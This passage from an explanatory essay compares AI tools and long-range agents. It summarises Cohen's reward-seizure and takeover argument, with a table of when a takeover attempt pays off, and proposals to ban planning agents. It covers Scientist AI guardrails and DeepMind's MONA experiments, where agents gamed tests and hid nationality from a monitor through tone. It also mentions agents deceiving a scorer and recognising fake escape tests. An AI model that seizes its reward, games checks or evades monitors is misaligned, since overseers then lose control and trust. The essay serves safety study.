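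Choosing informative data is a real advantage, but it doesn't require a long-range goal. The program could work as a tool, much as Karnofsky suggested, recommending to a doctor which dose to try next, and still find the cutoff in ten trials.

Gwern was right about the economics. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) describes asking Claude for a program to search his writing, which he had sought help with for years. In under an hour, while he worked on an essay, Claude copied his website, installed the software, and built the search system and its interface. A year earlier, Claude could do each of these steps but not combine them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but his account fits the growth METR measured in the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

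The argument about learning has held up less well. Language models got most of their broad knowledge from text that people had selected. Gwern's essay acknowledges part of this in a later aside, noting how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. This also weakens the case for tools, since a system trained only to predict may still be able to imitate an agent.

Advice also has consequences. Gwern points out that Google Maps changes the traffic it reports on, because drivers follow its directions, and routes that are good for each driver can make a neighbourhood worse for everyone. A written summary can also leave out a plan's most important drawback.

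### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned the assumption, usual in studies of advanced AI, that it would be a single agent pursuing its own goals. He proposed treating AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. A service can translate far better than any person without making long-term plans. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI could speed up its own progress without any one system directing it. Drexler described agents as "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in the reference page *Comprehensive AI services*).

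AI has developed partly as Drexler expected. Companies sell agents as products, and most of these agents work on one task and stop. Gwern summarises Drexler as also expecting narrow systems to win out economically, but the same general model now translates, writes software and does research.

Boundaries between services also have to hold in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had a limited task, but they pursued a common plan for days once they could exchange messages. Drexler's scheme is still a sensible way to organise AI, but enforcing the limits on each service requires something more reliable than a definition of its task.

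### Why a reward maximiser might seize its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) contains the most carefully stated argument against long-range agents. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain it with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward.

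All the agent's experience is consistent with reward depending on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which by holding a paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward is then 1 whatever the box displays, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

Cohen set out the assumptions in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy Podcast:

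- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost.
- It doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with its feedback could bring high reward.
- Experimenting with its feedback isn't very costly.
- Some course of action open to it would let it take control from people.

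An agent that meets all five would probably take control of its reward and set it to the maximum. After that, it could gain only by making an interruption less likely. The chance of an interruption never quite reaches zero, so the agent could always put more energy to some use, such as protecting the camera from asteroids or people. The University of Oxford, where Cohen did the work, says such an agent would leave people no energy for things like growing food.

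An agent's horizon affects whether it would gain by trying to take over the camera. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.8 a day for doing its job, but could instead spend ten days getting nothing while it attempts the takeover. If it succeeds, it gets 1 a day for the rest of the episode. If it fails, people shut it down and it gets nothing more. With a chance of success p and an episode of H days, the attempt has a higher expected reward than doing the job when p × (H − 10) is greater than 0.8 × H.

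| Chance of success | Length of episode above which the attempt pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 days |
| 95% | About 63 days |
| 90% | 90 days |
| 85% | 170 days |
| 80% or less | Never |

In an eighty-four-day episode like the Spanish tutor's, the attempt is worthwhile for an agent with a 95% chance of success but not for one with a 90% chance. More capable agents are therefore dangerous in shorter episodes. The table also suggests a remedy, which is to reward honest work more. If an agent already earned 0.99 a day from honest work, the attempt would be worthwhile only with a chance of success above 99%, however long the episode.

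Avoiding interruption also becomes more valuable over longer periods. An agent with a 1% chance of being permanently shut down each day can expect to work about 9.5 days over a ten-day period, and cutting the risk to 0.1% adds less than half a day. Over 1,000 days, the same cut raises its expected working time from about 99 days to about 632.

### Where the premises might fail

The first premise has become easier to accept since AI began to settle open problems in mathematics. The others are more doubtful.

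An agent need not explore as boldly as the second premise requires. Cohen has worked on agents that consider every plausible hypothesis and judge an action by the lowest reward it would bring under any of them. Such an agent would leave the camera alone if covering it would bring a low reward under even one plausible hypothesis. It would presumably also pass up many useful actions that nobody had tried.

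Turner objects to the third premise on the grounds that a system trained on rewards may never come to want reward. Cohen accepts that many people would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody knows enough about the brain to explain why. He expects capable reinforcement learners to be different, because an agent that is open-minded about where reward comes from will usually collect more of it. In the o3 experiments, the model broke a promise to please a grader, which partly supports Cohen but falls well short of showing that it wanted to take over the grader.

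Developers can try to make the fourth premise false by watching the agent and shutting it down at the first sign of tampering. This would work best on an agent that had to experiment to find out which hypothesis is true. A language model's training data includes text about reward and how companies measure it, so the model may be able to identify the true hypothesis without experimenting.

The fifth premise depends on the world as well as the agent, since people can make their infrastructure harder to take over. They might also use weaker AI systems to watch stronger ones. Cohen doubts that this would work if the weaker systems are also reinforcement learners, because an agent that had seized control could offer them more reward than people could.

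Designers have the most direct control over the table's other assumption, a long horizon. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and optimizes only for reward in the current episode. When the person presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may be able to predict how its advice will change the world, but none of those changes can affect its reward. Cohen concedes that this setup would be inconvenient for many businesses.

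The argument is strong for the idealised agent it describes but weaker for today's systems. Cohen himself calls language models an "unholy hybrid" because they are technically reinforcement learners but get most of their strength from imitating people.

### A ban on agents that nobody can test

In 2024, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed in *Science* that governments should prohibit some agents. They defined a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. According to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, the proposal would bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and governments would strictly control the resources needed to build them.

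They favour a ban over a safety test because the test might be impossible. Testing whether an agent would escape requires giving it a chance to escape, and a capable agent might take it. Testers could offer a fake chance, but an agent that recognised the fake would behave well until it was released. Cohen points out that fake chances could work on weaker agents for years, and produce hundreds of papers, then fail on the first agent able to recognise them.

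Regulators can't directly measure an agent's ability to escape. Cohen suggests listing the dangerous capabilities that would indicate it, then estimating how much computation and what kind of training an agent would need to acquire them. Systems trained with less computation would be exempt, as would systems that only imitate people. Other countries could adopt the same rules by treaty, and governments could relax them once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

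The proposal has several weak points. The definition doesn't settle whether a week is a long time horizon, which matters for agents that can already do a week's work. A limit on training computation misses models that perform better when they compute for longer during use. *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which would at least measure something closer to the danger. The exemption for imitators would cover few of today's agents, because developers have trained nearly all of them on rewards as well. Cohen admits that any workable boundary would also stop some harmless systems, but he thinks waiting for a precise one is riskier.

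### A scientist that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead of systems that pursue long-range goals. It would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

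The 2025 paper, which Cohen co-wrote, is stricter here than he was in his interview. Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, since even a very good imitation of a human organisation would behave like one. The paper warns that people deceive each other and try to preserve themselves, and that a machine that copied these habits could run many instances at once and share information much faster than people do. The Scientist AI is therefore meant to explain what people do and say without copying them.

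It is also meant to consider several theories at once. Suppose someone asks whether a proposed action will cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a 90% chance of being right, the risk is 0.1%. Under another, which has a 10% chance, the risk is 20%. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 0.1%. Weighting both by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%.

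Bengio and colleagues want to use such answers to help human scientists, to help researchers build more capable AI safely, and to provide a guardrail on agents. The guardrail would estimate the chance that each action an agent proposed would cause harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit set by people. With a limit of 1%, it would block the action in the example, whereas a system that relied only on the more likely theory would allow it.

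A predictor can influence events too. If a trusted system forecasts that a candidate will lose an election, some supporters may stay home and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn to choose forecasts that have this effect. Bengio and colleagues would therefore use a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. They would also ask the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect.

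Bengio and his colleagues argue that more computing power would make such a system safer, because its training objective has only one best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring it closer to them. This hope is reasonable but has not yet been confirmed. The paper presents a research plan, which Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to carry out.

The main objection is that a simple loop can turn a predictor into an agent. Suppose a programmer is considering three edits, asks a predictor for the chance that the tests will pass after each one, and gets 20%, 55% and 40%. A few lines of code could make the second edit, run the tests, add the result to the data and ask again. The combined system pursues a goal, although the predictor inside it does not. ReAct did much the same with a language model in 2022, and Karnofsky's account of tools had already implied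 that they differ from agents only in their last step.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. When a few lines of code run a predictor in a loop to pursue a goal, people can read and change the goal in that code, whereas any goal an agent learns from rewards is somewhere in its weights. An honest predictor would also report the risks of a plan to anyone who asked.

The loop can still raise the original worry. If its owner asks which plan is most likely to keep a company profitable for ten years, a truthful answer may include making the plan hard to stop. This can happen even if the predictor has no goals, because the question itself sets the ten-year horizon. A guardrail could block the plan, but only if the owner leaves it on. Scientist AI could therefore protect people from accidents caused by an agent's hidden goals. It offers much less protection from someone who wants a dangerous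 agent, and Bengio and colleagues accept that some people might want one.

### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a less drastic approach, which is to still build agents but change how training makes them plan. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks need several steps that work only in combination, and a person checking each step may not notice anything wrong.

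MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of:

immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer can be a person, a program or another model. Its approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

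In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Some invented results show the temptation this creates:

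| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training counts when judging the tests | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| What MONA counts when judging the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests, whereas MONA gives the model no reason to prefer either trivial or demanding ones. In ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. They got higher rewards than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, which made the setting somewhat artificial.

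In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while checking whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70% of the time.

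Over five runs, the ordinary agents scored higher than they could have without using nationality, yet the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The agents had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, one agent mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The MONA agents did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing it hardly affected their decisions.

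The third experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The episode ended when the camera saw a box go in, so the intended result was one box in the hole. An agent could instead block the camera with one box and then push in both, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed to plan a few steps ahead to do the job well. Even with very inaccurate approval, some planning horizon let the agent do the job well but was too short for it to learn to block the camera.

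### What MONA costs

The overseer has to judge actions in advance, which is what Silver and Sutton want AI to escape. Farquhar and colleagues tested the alternative in the loan task by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy, and the decisions depended on nationality again. Real outcomes are a better guide than an overseer in Go, where the rules define winning perfectly, but a worse one when the measured outcome rewards something people don't want.

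In principle, MONA need not reduce an agent's performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is perfect. They also prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. The agent can do better because it always picks the action from which the expert would do best, even if the expert would have picked a different one.

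Real overseers make mistakes, and they will tend to reject good ideas they don't understand. An agent trained with MONA would therefore have had great difficulty learning AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol. Overseers could judge better by holding a prediction market or commissioning research on a proposed action, but that would make training slow and expensive.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises the ten test questions and returns the expected answers. Developers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and a very capable agent might do serious damage in one small step. Krueger and colleagues found, when they selected among myopic learners, that short-sighted training does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

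Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice most hacks and correct the reward. This advice seems weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents spent days on a plan to deceive their scorer. But a developer who adopts MONA must accept an agent that earns less of the measured reward. In the programming experiment, the agents that earned more of this reward wrote worse programs, so anyone who compared agents by reward would have chosen the worse programmers.
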